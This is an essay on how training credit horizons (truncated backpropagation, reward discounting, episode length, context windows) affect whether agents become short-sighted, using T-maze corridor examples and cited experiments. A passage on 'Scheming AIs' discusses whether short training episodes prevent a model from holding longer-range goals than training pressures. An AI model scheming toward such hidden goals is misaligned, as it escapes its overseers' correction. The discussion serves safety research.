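# Whether limits on training credit horizons make learned agents short-sighted

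## Credit horizons and three kinds of short-sightedness

A credit horizon is the longest delay over which a training signal can change the computation that helped cause it. Learning systems that work on long sequences nearly always have one, because tracing every error or reward back to everything that led up to it takes a lot of memory, and the calculation tends to become unstable over long spans. So engineers stop the backward pass after a fixed number of steps, give distant rewards less weight, or end each practice run early. One worry is that agents trained this way will be short-sighted. Some AI safety researchers have hoped they will be, reasoning that an agent indifferent to the far future has little reason to scheme for it.

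The underlying problem is credit assignment, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) restates it as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes. When a player wins a game, for example, the result doesn't show which moves deserve the credit. The problem has grown as tasks have become longer. Language model agents that browse the web or repair code now train on runs of 10 to more than 100 turns. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, these runs routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (word pieces) or more, and often the only reward is a single score at the end.

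### How training reaches back in time

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the operations that produced it. An operation that this backward pass never reaches gets no correction from that loss, however much it affected the loss.

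A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it combines the new input with its recurrent state, a vector carried over from the previous step. In *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) write this as *h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})*, where *x_t* is the input and *h_t* the state at step *t*, with the same weights at every step. The state is the network's only memory, so information from step 0 can affect step 100 only if it persists through a hundred updates. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) treats the whole run as one very deep network and computes gradients from the losses back to the first step. For a text of a thousand tokens, this involves a chain of about a thousand matrix products, along which gradients can shrink toward zero or grow uncontrollably. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has direct access to the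 earlier items in its context window, the stretch of the sequence that it receives as input.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It is not told which action was right. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a trip through a maze, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto define the agent's goal as maximising the expected return, not the next reward.

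Gradients cannot pass back through an environment like a maze, so most methods attach the return, or an estimate of it, to each action as a number in the loss. Training then makes an action more probable if high returns followed it. A late event can therefore correct an early step in two ways. A gradient can pass back through the network's memory, or the return can credit the early action directly. Limiting one of these routes may leave the other intact.

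### One corridor, several horizons

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees a cue pointing left or right at step 0. It then walks past walls that all look alike and reaches a T-junction at step 100. Turning either way ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward only if it turns the way the cue pointed.

Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, trained agents in a maze of this kind, with corridors of 5 to 70 steps. The agent earned 4 points for the correct turn and lost 0.1 for a wrong turn or for standing still. It used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells, and learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 steps, and less reliably as corridors got longer. Bakker noted that the task is hard because the agent gets no practice on shorter versions of the same dependency, since the cue matters only for the turn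 at the end of the corridor.

Now let an engineer set a horizon of 20 steps. What happens depends on which horizon it is.

A gradient cutoff is a point in time where backpropagation stops. Truncated BPTT places these cutoffs at regular intervals, and the number of steps between them is the truncation length. IEEE's *Backpropagation through time* describes the forward pass as still carrying the state across each cutoff. With a truncation length of 20, the outcome at the junction can correct how the agent reads its state over the last stretch of corridor, but not how it stored the cue at step 0. The cue may still survive in the state, and if it does, the agent can learn to act on it. The cutoff also doesn't limit the return, which can still credit each forward step that led to the junction.

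A reward horizon is the delay beyond which reward no longer counts, or hardly counts, in the training objective. Discounting creates a soft horizon by giving later rewards less weight. A mild discount mostly makes the agent hurry. *Dive into Deep Learning*'s chapter *Markov Decision Process (MDP)* notes that discounting encourages short routes to the goal. With a reward horizon of 20 steps, though, an agent at the start of the corridor has no reason to set out, because the prize is too far off to count. If a conveyor belt carries the agent instead, this problem largely disappears. The turn at step 100 is rewarded immediately, so training can still teach the agent to store the cue for it if BPTT covers the whole episode.

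The end of an episode is a stricter kind of reward horizon. If every training episode stops at step 20, the agent never reaches the junction and never learns what the cue is for. Most set-ups also wipe the agent's memory at that point, so the end of the episode cuts off reward, gradient and information together. *Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) is one exception, because it strings several episodes into one trial and lets the agent keep its memory from one episode to the next.

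An agent with a short context window can't see events from before the window. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) distinguish recurrent policies, whose context is in principle unlimited, from transformer policies, whose context is limited. If the window holds 20 steps, the cue is no longer in the input when the agent reaches the junction, and better training signals don't help. The agent has to guess unless it has learned to mark the cue in its own behaviour, for example by keeping to the left-hand wall all the way to the junction.

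### What "short-sighted" can mean

"Short-sighted", like "horizon", is ambiguous. It can mean that an agent cannot use early information. It can also mean that the agent does not prepare, so its computation at each step serves only that step and stores or works out nothing for later ones. Or it can mean that the agent gives later consequences no weight when it chooses what to do. A person can be short-sighted in one of these senses but not another. For example, someone with amnesia may save more diligently for retirement than someone with an excellent memory.

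| Limit, set to 20 steps | What it removes | Short-sightedness it bears on | Effect in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cutoff | Correction of early computation by later losses | Not preparing for later steps | Nothing directly trains the agent to store the cue |
| Reward horizon | The weight of distant rewards | Not weighing later consequences | The agent has no reason to head for the junction |
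| Context window | Early inputs | Being unable to use early information | The cue is missing when the agent must turn |

A gradient cutoff can produce the same failure as a short context window. An agent that never learned to store the cue cannot use it at the junction, so it guesses and is right half the time, as it would if the cue had fallen outside its context window. To identify the cause, an experimenter would have to change one limit while holding the other fixed.

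Ni and colleagues did something similar for memory and credit. They define a policy's memory length as the smallest number of recent steps that determines its choice of action. The credit assignment length is the number of steps of reward one must add up before the best current action scores higher than the alternatives. They built two versions of the corridor. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees the cue where it starts and receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule. The memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is 1 because every wasted step is penalized immediately. In the Active T-Maze, the cue is one step to the left of the start, away from the junction. Going to look at it brings no benefit until the final turn, so the credit assignment length is also the whole episode.

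Transformer agents solved the passive version with up to 1,500 steps between cue and turn, whereas LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active version, both failed at 250. The transformers had more than enough memory, their context covered the full episode, and they reached the junction, but they did not learn that a detour on the first step would lead to a reward on the last. The networks had at most four layers, so the failure at 250 steps is little evidence of what a large model can manage. The more durable finding is that an agent can remember a cue across a delay six times as long as one at which it fails to learn that an early action leads to a later reward.

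*Memo* also separates the gradient cutoff from the context window. Gupta and colleagues trained agents to find a series of objects in simulated homes. After each segment of roughly 256 steps, the transformer writes 32 summary tokens, which it then uses in place of the raw observations. In one comparison, all the summaries stayed readable, but gradients reached only those from the two preceding segments. Agents trained with this cutoff improved less with experience in a new home than agents whose gradients ran through all the segments of a 4,096-step run. The advantage of the full gradients had disappeared by about 16,000 steps of testing, far beyond the training length.

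In another comparison, the researchers left training unchanged but discarded old memories during testing, keeping a window of 1,024 tokens. The *Memo* agent did as well as before or slightly better, whereas the gradient cutoff had hurt performance even though the agent could still see its whole past. This test result depends on the size of the window, which held summaries of about 6,000 steps. A window too short to include the last sighting of an object would presumably have hurt performance.

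### The naive claim

The naive claim is that an agent trained with a horizon of *k* steps behaves as if nothing beyond *k* steps mattered. If so, the agent would fail in the corridor with *k* = 20, whichever horizon the engineer had in mind.

Similar claims appear in reputable sources. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*'s chapter *Backpropagation Through Time*, a model trained with truncation learns mainly short-range effects and neglects longer-range ones. The chapter presents this as an advantage because it favours simpler and more stable models. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, treat it as a problem. They write that truncation favours short-term dependencies because it biases the gradient estimate, which then loses the usual convergence guarantees. Sutton and Barto call an agent "myopic" when its discount rate is zero, meaning that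 only the immediate reward counts, and more farsighted as the rate approaches one.

None of them goes as far as the naive claim. A bias in the gradient is a property of the training signal and doesn't settle what the network ends up computing. Sutton and Barto use "myopic" to describe what the agent's objective contains. Getting from there to the naive claim requires assuming both that an agent acquires only what training directly corrects or rewards and that the different kinds of horizon are interchangeable. The T-maze and *Memo* results already count against the second assumption.

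Early evidence also counts against the other assumption. In an experiment in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), an agent saw a visual cue in a room, was held for 280 steps in a tiny space where it could not move and its view never changed, and then had to choose between two goals. One recurrent design consistently mastered the task even under heavily truncated BPTT, but the rival designs did not, although the task required remembering only a single bit. An agent can therefore remember a cue for longer than the gradient cutoff, but whether it does depends on the network.

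A short reward horizon may also fail to limit how far ahead an agent's goals extend. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span of time over which training directly pressures a model, and distinguishes it from the span that the model's goals cover, which could be longer. Training on short episodes would push against longer-range goals that reduce the model's reward within the episode, but would put no direct pressure on those that don't.

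## What truncated backpropagation leaves out of the gradient

The naive claim depends on the assumption that a network learns only what training directly corrects. To test that assumption on gradient cutoffs, we need to know which corrections a cutoff removes. We can identify them with the chain rule, which splits the gradient into one term for each earlier step.

### The gradient as a sum over earlier steps

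Let *h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}, θ)* be the recurrent update, with θ standing for all the weights, and let *L_t* be the loss at step *t*. The network uses the same weights at every step, so a change in θ affects *L_t* through what it does at step *t*, at step *t* − 1, and so on back to step 0. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient as a sum over these steps:

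*dL_t/dθ = Σ_{k=0}^{t} (∂L_t/∂h_t) · (J_t · J_{t−1} · … · J_{k+1}) · (∂⁺h_k/∂θ)*

The last factor is the effect of the weights on the state at step *k* with the previous state held fixed. Each *J_i* is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the state at step *i* − 1 changes the state at step *i*. Their product converts a change in the state at step *k* into the resulting change at step *t*, and the first factor converts that into a change in the loss.

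Truncated BPTT with truncation length *K* keeps the *K* most recent terms and drops the rest:

*dL_t/dθ ≈ Σ_{k=t−K+1}^{t} (the same terms)*

In the corridor, with a truncation length of 20, the gradient of the loss at the turn keeps the terms for steps 81 to 100 and omits those for steps 0 to 80, so no remaining term links the turn to the cue at step 0. Losses near the start of the corridor can't make up for this, because the right action there is to walk forward whatever the cue showed.

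Truncation affects some weights more than others. Suppose the network's memory is a single number. The network stores the cue as *h_0 = w·x_0*, where *x_0* is +1 for right and −1 for left, then multiplies the state by *a* at every step, since the walls add nothing. At the junction the state is *a^100·w·x_0*. The writing weight *w* acted only at step 0, so truncation reduces its gradient to exactly zero. The retention weight *a* acted at all 100 later steps, which contribute equally to its gradient, and truncation keeps 20 of those contributions. The truncated gradient for *a* therefore has the right sign and a fifth of the full size. If the state already holds a faint trace of the cue, training can strengthen it, which is one way memory can outlast the cutoff. If *w* starts at zero, the state holds no trace of the cue, and truncated training never creates one.

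Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, found a similar split in a richer network with truncation to a single step, the shortest possible. They compared the direction of the gradient term that truncation keeps with that of the terms it omits. The two rarely conflicted for the gates that control how long memory persists. For the weights that write into memory, agreement was near zero and sometimes negative, in which case following the kept term would have made long-range behaviour worse. They therefore leave the writing weights at their random initial values and train only how the network retains and reads what it has stored.

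A popular way to implement truncation shortens the reach further by cutting the sequence into blocks of *K* steps and backpropagating only within each block. A loss at the end of a block reaches back *K* steps, but a loss at the beginning reaches only its own step. With blocks of 20, the average reach is about 10 steps, and if a block starts at the junction, the loss at the turn corrects nothing before it. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, point out that this gives short delays too much weight. They backpropagate through 2*K* steps for each group of *K* losses, so that every loss reaches back at least *K* steps.

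### Why the missing terms need not average out

A fixed cutoff omits the same terms from the gradient at every update, so more data doesn't bring them back. Training on small random batches also gives inexact gradients, but those errors differ from batch to batch and largely cancel over many updates. If the omitted terms point the same way as the kept ones, training may only slow down, but if they point the opposite way and are larger, every update goes in the wrong direction.

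Tallec and Ollivier built a synthetic task to produce the second case. It has a row of 23 units and one adjustable number, θ. At each step, every unit averages its value with its right-hand neighbour's and then adds a signal, +θ for the ten units on the left and −θ for the thirteen on the right. The goal is to bring the leftmost unit to 1. Raising θ pushes that unit up at first, through its near neighbours, and later pushes it down by more as the negative signals arrive. Tallec and Ollivier compare θ to the daily dose of a drug whose effects change with the delay. If θ stays constant, the leftmost unit settles at −6θ, so the solution is θ = −1/6.

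Truncated BPTT diverged with truncation lengths of 10 and 100 and converged with 200. The failure at 100 is surprising, because a signal from the far end needs only about 44 steps on average to travel the whole row. The blocks account for it. Losses early in a block reach back only a few steps, where the effect of θ is strongly positive, and they outweigh the losses later in the block. For a slowly changing θ, one can work out from the task's equations how strongly θ appears to affect the leftmost unit, averaged over a block:

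| Truncation length | Apparent effect of θ (true value −6) | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.5 | Diverged |
| 100 | +0.6 | Diverged |
| 200 | −2.7 | Converged |

When the gradient has the wrong sign, each update moves θ further from the solution, and a smaller learning rate only slows the divergence. The sign flips at a truncation length of about 110. If every loss reached back at least 100 steps, as in the arrangement that Aicher and colleagues use, the apparent effect would be almost exactly −6. So the failure at 100 is due more to the use of blocks than to the 100-step reach itself. The failure at 10 is more basic, because no loss reaches back far enough to register a negative signal.

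### Random cutoffs and their price

Tallec and Ollivier correct for truncation by placing the cutoffs at random and reweighting the backward signal. At each step the backward pass stops with probability *c*. If it continues, the algorithm multiplies the signal by 1/(1 − *c*). A term that spans *m* steps then survives with probability (1 − *c*)^*m* and, when it does, has a weight of 1/(1 − *c*)^*m*. Its average contribution equals what full BPTT would give, so the estimate is unbiased. Without the reweighting, random cutoffs would still favour short delays, because long terms survive less often.

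Reweighting increases the variance of the gradient estimate. In the corridor, an average truncation length of 20 means *c* = 0.05. The term linking the turn to the cue spans 100 steps, so it survives in only about one episode in 170, and is then multiplied by about 170. The estimate is correct on average, but a learner would have to take small steps over a great many episodes to benefit from it. Tallec and Ollivier reduce the variance by making a cutoff less likely the longer the backward pass has gone without one. With the mildest setting in their experiments, the weight on the cue's term would fall to just under 50, though it would still grow as a power of the delay.

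On the row of units, all five runs of this method converged with an average truncation length of only 16. The benefit was much smaller on ordinary text. Tallec and Ollivier trained an LSTM to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with truncation lengths either fixed at 50 or random with an average of 50. Random truncation gave a test error of 1.40 bits per character, compared with 1.43 for fixed truncation, but fitted the training data slightly less well. Other researchers had reported 1.26 to 1.38 for similar networks, so the training set-up mattered at least as much as the bias from truncation. The benefit may have been small because text prediction contains few cases where a long-range effect reverses a short-range one.

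The reweighting trick long predates its use in backpropagation. *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (2019) traces it to unpublished work by John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, and places Tallec and Ollivier's method in a family of "Russian roulette" estimators. Some unbiased methods need no backward pass. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes one that adds random perturbations to the weights, runs the model forward in short stretches, and credits each loss to all the perturbations accumulated so far. It also gives a noisy estimate. Real-time recurrent learning, which Elsayed and colleagues use as a reference, avoids the noise by carrying forward the derivative of every number in the state with respect to every weight. With 1,000 numbers in the state and a million weights,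 it must update a billion derivatives at each step.

### When the omitted terms are small

Truncated BPTT would hardly have become standard if its gradients were usually as bad as in the row of units. Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, give conditions under which they are good. They consider a segment running from step *r* to step *s* and ask how far the contribution of a step *t* inside it, meaning the effect of the weights at that step on the losses there and later, differs from its value in full BPTT. The error is at most

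*A·ρ^(t−r) + B·ρ^(s−t)*

where *A* and *B* are constants and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, bounds the rate at which the influence of a past state fades. The first term comes from the past boundary. Schiller and Müller start each segment from a zero state, so early in the segment the network lacks the memory it would otherwise have. This term vanishes if the true state carries over from the previous segment. The second term comes from the future boundary, beyond which losses no longer send corrections back.

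The factor depends strongly on ρ. At 50 steps from a boundary, it is about 0.005 for ρ = 0.9 and about 0.6 for ρ = 0.99. With ρ = 0.99, it takes more than 500 steps to fall to 0.005. The constant *B* also contains a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), so it is ten times larger for ρ = 0.99 than for ρ = 0.9 if everything else stays the same.

Schiller and Müller checked the pattern on a benchmark in which a small recurrent network has to reproduce a physical system's output from its input. The median gradient error was 1.33 with no extra steps on either side of the stretch used for the update, and 0.012 with 40 extra steps on each side. More accurate gradients did not consistently produce better models. After 5,000 updates, the test error was 1.51 times that of full BPTT with 10 extra steps per side, 2.25 times with 20, and 1.12 times with 40. The bound applies to the gradient at one fixed setting of the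 weights, but training passes through thousands of settings.

The bound also assumes that the network forgets exponentially, so two copies that start in different states and then receive the same input must converge. In the corridor, an agent that saw a left cue and one that saw a right cue receive the same input from step 1 until the junction. With ρ = 0.9, the difference between their states would shrink by a factor of nearly 40,000 by the time they had to turn. The theorem therefore covers networks that cannot do the task in practice. Their truncated gradients are accurate because the distant terms are tiny, and those terms are tiny because the networks have not learned to use the distant past. This gives no reason to expect truncated training to find a solution with a long memory.

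The same difficulty affects methods that choose the truncation length automatically. Aicher and colleagues periodically run a longer backward pass, measure how fast the gradient decays with delay, and pick the shortest truncation length that keeps the estimated bias below a chosen fraction δ of the true gradient. They prove that if the actual bias stays below such a fraction, and δ is less than 1, training still approaches a point where the true gradient is nearly zero. Their bound on the remaining gradient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 for δ = 0.5 and 10 for δ = 0.9. In the row of units, the bias is about 1.1 times the true gradient at a truncation length of 100 and 0.55 times at 200, which is consistent with training diverging at 100 and converging at 200.

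They tested the method on a copying task, in which a network reads ten random symbols and must reproduce them ten steps later. Training failed with a truncation length of 5, and with a length of 30 it was much slower than with the better choices. The adaptive method did as well as the best fixed length or better. It chose short lengths at first, because gradients in the untrained network died out quickly, and longer ones as the network learned to remember. It could do this because the symbols were only ten steps away and the task allowed gradual progress. In the corridor, gradients would fade just as rapidly in an untrained network, so the method would judge a length of 20 sufficient, and nothing within 20 steps of the junction would show that it was too short.

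González-Zamora, Tandeo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models*, found a similar change over training in a model of the Lorenz-63 equations, a simplified description of atmospheric convection. They measured the cosine similarity between truncated and exact gradients, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Before training, it was above 0.8 at every setting they tried. After training, it fell rapidly as runs got longer and truncation lengths got shorter. The difference arose because the untrained model settled to a fixed point, while the trained one was chaotic. Training with truncation lengths as short as 2 steps, on runs of 12, still reproduced the two-lobed shape of the system's trajectories. The next state in these equations depends only on the current one, so the model could succeed without learning long-delay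 memory.

A simpler remedy for errors at the past boundary is a burn-in phase, in which the network processes the first *m* steps of a segment before its predictions start to count. In *Tuning the Burn-in Phase in Training Recurrent Neural Networks Improves Their Performance*, Schiller, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss in performance from these errors shrinks roughly exponentially with *m*, again assuming a network that forgets. On data from an electrical circuit, with segments of 200 steps, a burn-in of 110 steps cut the test error by 79%. On several other datasets, the error changed by a few percent in either direction. Burn-in gives the network a more realistic state to start from. Because gradients still flow through the burn-in steps, the gradient of every loss that counts reaches back at least *m* steps, but it still omits all terms from before the segment.

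### When full backpropagation fails too

A network that fails in the corridor under truncated BPTT might also have failed under full BPTT, because the cue's term contains a product of 100 Jacobians. If each shrinks the signal to 0.9 of its size, about 0.00003 of it remains. If each enlarges it by 5%, the signal grows about 130-fold. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. Pascanu and colleagues show that in a linear network, gradients must vanish over long delays if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1 in absolute value, and can explode only if it is above 1. The same threshold holds for networks with tanh activation.

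Vanishing gradients and truncation can produce the same failure, but they call for different remedies. If the signal is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, raising the truncation length from 20 to 101 restores the cue's term to the sum but changes almost nothing. The network needs different starting weights or a different design, such as an LSTM whose gates can keep the factor close to 1. If the factor is 0.99, the longer truncation length restores a term with 37% of its original strength, so the cutoff was the obstacle.

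A gradient cutoff also differs from a vanishing gradient because it changes only the backward pass, leaving intact how strongly the present state depends on the past one. The Jacobian product that carries corrections backward measures that dependence, so when the product vanishes, small changes in the past no longer affect the present. Even then, the network may not have forgotten everything. It can store a cue by settling into one of two stable states. Small disturbances then die out, and so does the gradient, but the network stays in that state.

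Long memories can be hard to learn even when the product stays near 1. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) show in *Recurrent neural networks* that as a network remembers for longer, its state becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights, because each change acts at every step and the effects accumulate. In a memory that stores a single number and receives uncorrelated inputs, raising the retention weight from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the state about 3 times larger, but its derivative with respect to that weight about 30 times larger. A step size that worked for short memories can then overshoot badly. Zucchet and Orvieto argue that LSTMs and state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, succeed partly because their design counteracts this sensitivity.

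When gradients explode, truncated backpropagation can work better than computing the exact gradient. In *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues trained a policy to make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, move forward. Their simulator, Brax, is differentiable, so gradients could pass back through the environment, unlike in a maze. Each run lasted 400 steps. Backpropagating through all of them never produced a useful policy, despite an extensive search over training settings. Small changes to the policy early in a run led to very different outcomes later, and the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. They also tried limiting the size of the gradient, a standard remedy that Pascanu and colleagues had proposed for recurrent networks, but no setting helped.

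Metz and colleagues then inserted gradient cutoffs at regular intervals. Long truncation lengths failed just as full backpropagation had. Short ones typically produced a robot that lunged a small distance forward and stayed on its feet. Only a narrow range of lengths in between produced a policy that walked.

The lunge looks like short-sightedness in the strict sense of ignoring later consequences, and here the cutoff can explain it directly. In the corridor, early actions still get credit through the return when the gradient does not reach them. In this version of Ant, a reward could affect an earlier action only through the gradient, so the gradient cutoff was also a reward horizon. An action got credit for the forward movement it produced before the next cutoff, but none for leaving the robot well placed to take another stride. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that credits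 actions using estimates of the return and needs no gradient through the simulator, easily outperformed every policy that Metz and colleagues had trained by backpropagation.

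## What recurrent networks remember past the cutoff

In the corridor with a truncation length of 20, truncated BPTT never corrects how the agent stores the cue, but the agent may still learn to use information more than 20 steps old. *Backpropagation Through Time For Networks With Long-Term Dependencies* (2021) takes a stricter view and describes truncated training as limited to dependencies shorter than the stretch between two cutoffs.

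*Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) applies the limit only to "stateless" training, which resets the recurrent state to zero at the start of every segment. In "stateful" training, the state carries over from one segment to the next, and Tallec and Ollivier note that a network can use the information this state holds about the distant past.

Stateful training was common for LSTM language models. Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses* that a model trained on the Penn Treebank would often carry its state through the entire million-token text without a reset, even though its gradients stopped after a fixed number of steps. Such a model can remember text from before the gradient cutoff, but only if something else in training teaches it what to store.

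### Writing, holding and reading

To use an early cue, a network has to write it into its state, hold it there while other inputs arrive, and read it when it is needed. A gradient cutoff affects these three operations differently.

In the earlier example of a memory that stores a single number, truncating at 20 steps removed the whole gradient of the writing weight *w* and four-fifths of the gradient of *a*, the weight that holds the cue. If we add a reading weight *r*, the agent's output at the junction is *r·a^100·w·x_0*. Truncation doesn't change the gradient of *r*, because *r* acts at the same step as the loss.

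Truncated training can always teach a network to use a cue at the junction, and usually to retain it for some of the steps before, as long as the network's state still contains a trace of the cue. It often does, because networks start with random weights, and a random network's state depends slightly on all its recent inputs. But the gradient from the junction cannot train the network to store the cue more clearly when it first appears.

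This changes if some corridors are short, say 10 steps in one episode out of ten. In those episodes, the gradient from the loss at the junction reaches back to the cue, so *w* gets a gradient. The network uses the same *w* in every episode, so once it has learned to write the cue in short corridors, it also writes it in long ones, even though the gradient there doesn't reach the cue.

Holding the cue doesn't carry over as easily from short corridors to long ones. With *a* = 0.95, about 60% of the cue remains after 10 steps, which is enough, but only 0.6% remains after 100. If a network trained only on short corridors, *a* could stay at 0.95. If it also trains on long ones, their truncated gradients push *a* upwards, because a faint trace of the cue remains to be strengthened. The network thus learns to write the cue in short episodes and to hold it better in long ones. This only works if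 training carries the state across the cutoffs. If it reset the state every 20 steps, the cue would be gone before the agent reached the end of a long corridor.

The argument also assumes that the same rule works in both short and long corridors. If the cue were an arrow in short corridors and a sound in long ones, learning to store the arrow might not help the network store the sound.

### Tests with and without short cases

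Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*, trained LSTMs on two standard memory tests. In the copying task, the network reads ten random digits from 1 to 8, then *T* blank inputs, then a signal to reproduce the digits. With *T* = 100, the network must remember each digit for more than 100 steps, and the training data contain no shorter examples. In the adding task, the network reads *T* numbers between 0 and 1, two of them marked, and must output the sum of those two. One marked number is always in the first half of the sequence and the other in the second.

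Trinh and colleagues tested an LSTM that read an image one pixel at a time and then classified it. The images were handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset (784 pixels) or small photographs from CIFAR10 (1,024 pixels). In one version of the digit task, they scrambled the pixels of every image into the same random order.

| Task | Truncation length | Truncated BPTT | Full BPTT |
|---|---|---|---|
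| Copying, *T* = 100 | 20 | 30.5% correct | 99.8% correct |
| Adding, *T* = 200 | 20 | Loss of 0.0011 | Loss below 0.00001 |
| Digits, normal pixel order | 300 | 11.3% correct | 98.3% correct |
| Digits, scrambled pixels | 300 | 88.8% correct | 89.4% correct |
| Photographs | 300 | 49.0% correct | 58.8% correct |

Sequence length doesn't explain this pattern. The two digit tasks have the same sequence and truncation lengths, yet truncation ruins performance on one and barely affects the other. The adding task requires memory over at least 100 steps, about as many as the copying task, yet networks trained with truncation nearly solve it.

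The difference probably depends on which steps the gradient can reach. In the adding task, the second marked number can fall anywhere in the second half of the sequence, so it falls within the last 20 steps in about one sequence in five. From those sequences, the network can learn to add a marked number to a running total. It can then use the same weights to add the first marked number, which no gradient ever reaches. Ke and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is hard to see how else the network could have learned the task.

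An earlier version of their paper, Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2017), lists the adding task among the simple tasks on which truncated BPTT fails. The scores don't support that. If the loss is the squared error, as is usual for this task, a network that always output 1 would have a loss of about 0.167, roughly 150 times that of the truncated LSTM.

Trinh and colleagues attribute the near-chance score on digits in normal order to the position of the informative pixels. The last 300 pixels come from the bottom of the image, which is largely blank, so the gradient reaches few informative ones. Scrambling spreads the informative pixels evenly over the sequence. The result on scrambled digits is weaker evidence of long memory than the result on the adding task, where the network can't get the sum right without the first number. With scrambled digits, 300 scattered pixels may be enough to recognise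 most of them.

In the copying task, nothing within the gradient's reach requires the network to store a digit. Even so, the truncated LSTM got 30.5% of the digits right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This is consistent with random weights leaving an accidental trace of the digits in the state, which the network then learns to hold and read. With *T* = 200, raising the truncation length from 5 to 20 increased accuracy from 17.1% to 35.8%, but raising it to 150, still shorter than the delay, brought no further gain (35.0%).

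Even without a cutoff, full BPTT scored 56.0% with *T* = 200 and only 35.9% with *T* = 300, the longest delay. The best truncated run scored 25.7% with *T* = 300, so most of the failure at that delay would have remained without the cutoff.

### Two ways to supply the missing signal

Ke and colleagues proposed sparse attentive backtracking, which lets the gradient skip most of the steps between a loss and an earlier state. The LSTM saves a copy of its state at regular intervals. At each step it scores all the saved states for relevance to the current state, then adds a weighted sum of the few highest-scoring ones to the current state. During training, the gradient flows back through these links to the chosen states, and a few steps further back from each. The gradient can thus correct a computation hundreds of steps before the loss while passing through only a few operations.

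This method's accuracy on the copying task was 100% at delays of *T* = 100 and *T* = 200, and 99.9% at *T* = 300. On the adding task with *T* = 200 and a truncation length of 10, its loss was 0.000002, far below the truncated LSTM's.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit, because the saved states also give the network a better memory. It no longer has to hold the digits in a single vector for 300 steps. As a control, Ke and colleagues used truncated updates to train a version that could attend to every saved state at once, and it got only 40.5% of the digits right on the copying task. So access to the past wasn't sufficient by itself, although this version was also harder to train.

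Trinh and colleagues added a second task without changing the network's memory. A separate decoder network had to reconstruct an earlier stretch of pixels from the LSTM's state at a random point in the image. This required the LSTM to store what it had seen, even if the gradient of the classification loss did not reach back that far. The gradients of both losses still stopped after 300 steps. Accuracy on the digits in normal order rose from 11.3% to 96.4%, close to the 98.3% of full BPTT. On the photographs it rose from 49.0% to 65.9%, better than full BPTT without the reconstruction task.

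They then reduced the reach of the classification loss while keeping the reconstruction task. With a reach of one step, the classification loss can teach the LSTM almost nothing about writing or holding information, yet the network still classified 46.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the classification loss trained only the layers that read the LSTM's final state, the score was 37.7%. These results come close to directly demonstrating that a network can use one signal to learn to write and hold information and another to learn to read it.

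### Cells that outlast the cutoff

The best-known evidence against a strict limit comes from Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code, with a truncation length of 100 characters. They then tracked individual memory cells, each of which holds one number, as the network read new text. One cell switched on at an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one, and in one example it stayed on for about 230 characters. They report that such cells reliably tracked quotations and comments much longer than 100 characters.

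Karpathy and colleagues suggest that these cells first develop on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones. Quotations could allow this because they range from a few words to a whole paragraph. They also found that early in training the LSTM's predictions most resembled those of a network that sees only the last character, then those of networks that see the last two, three and four. This fits their suggestion, but over much shorter lengths. They did not test it directly by removing all the short quotations from the training text and checking whether the cell still appeared.

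Another cell counts the characters since the last line break. The lines in *War and Peace* were only about 70 characters long, so the gradient could cover a whole line. The cell is therefore not a second case of memory beyond the cutoff, though accounts of this work sometimes present it as one.

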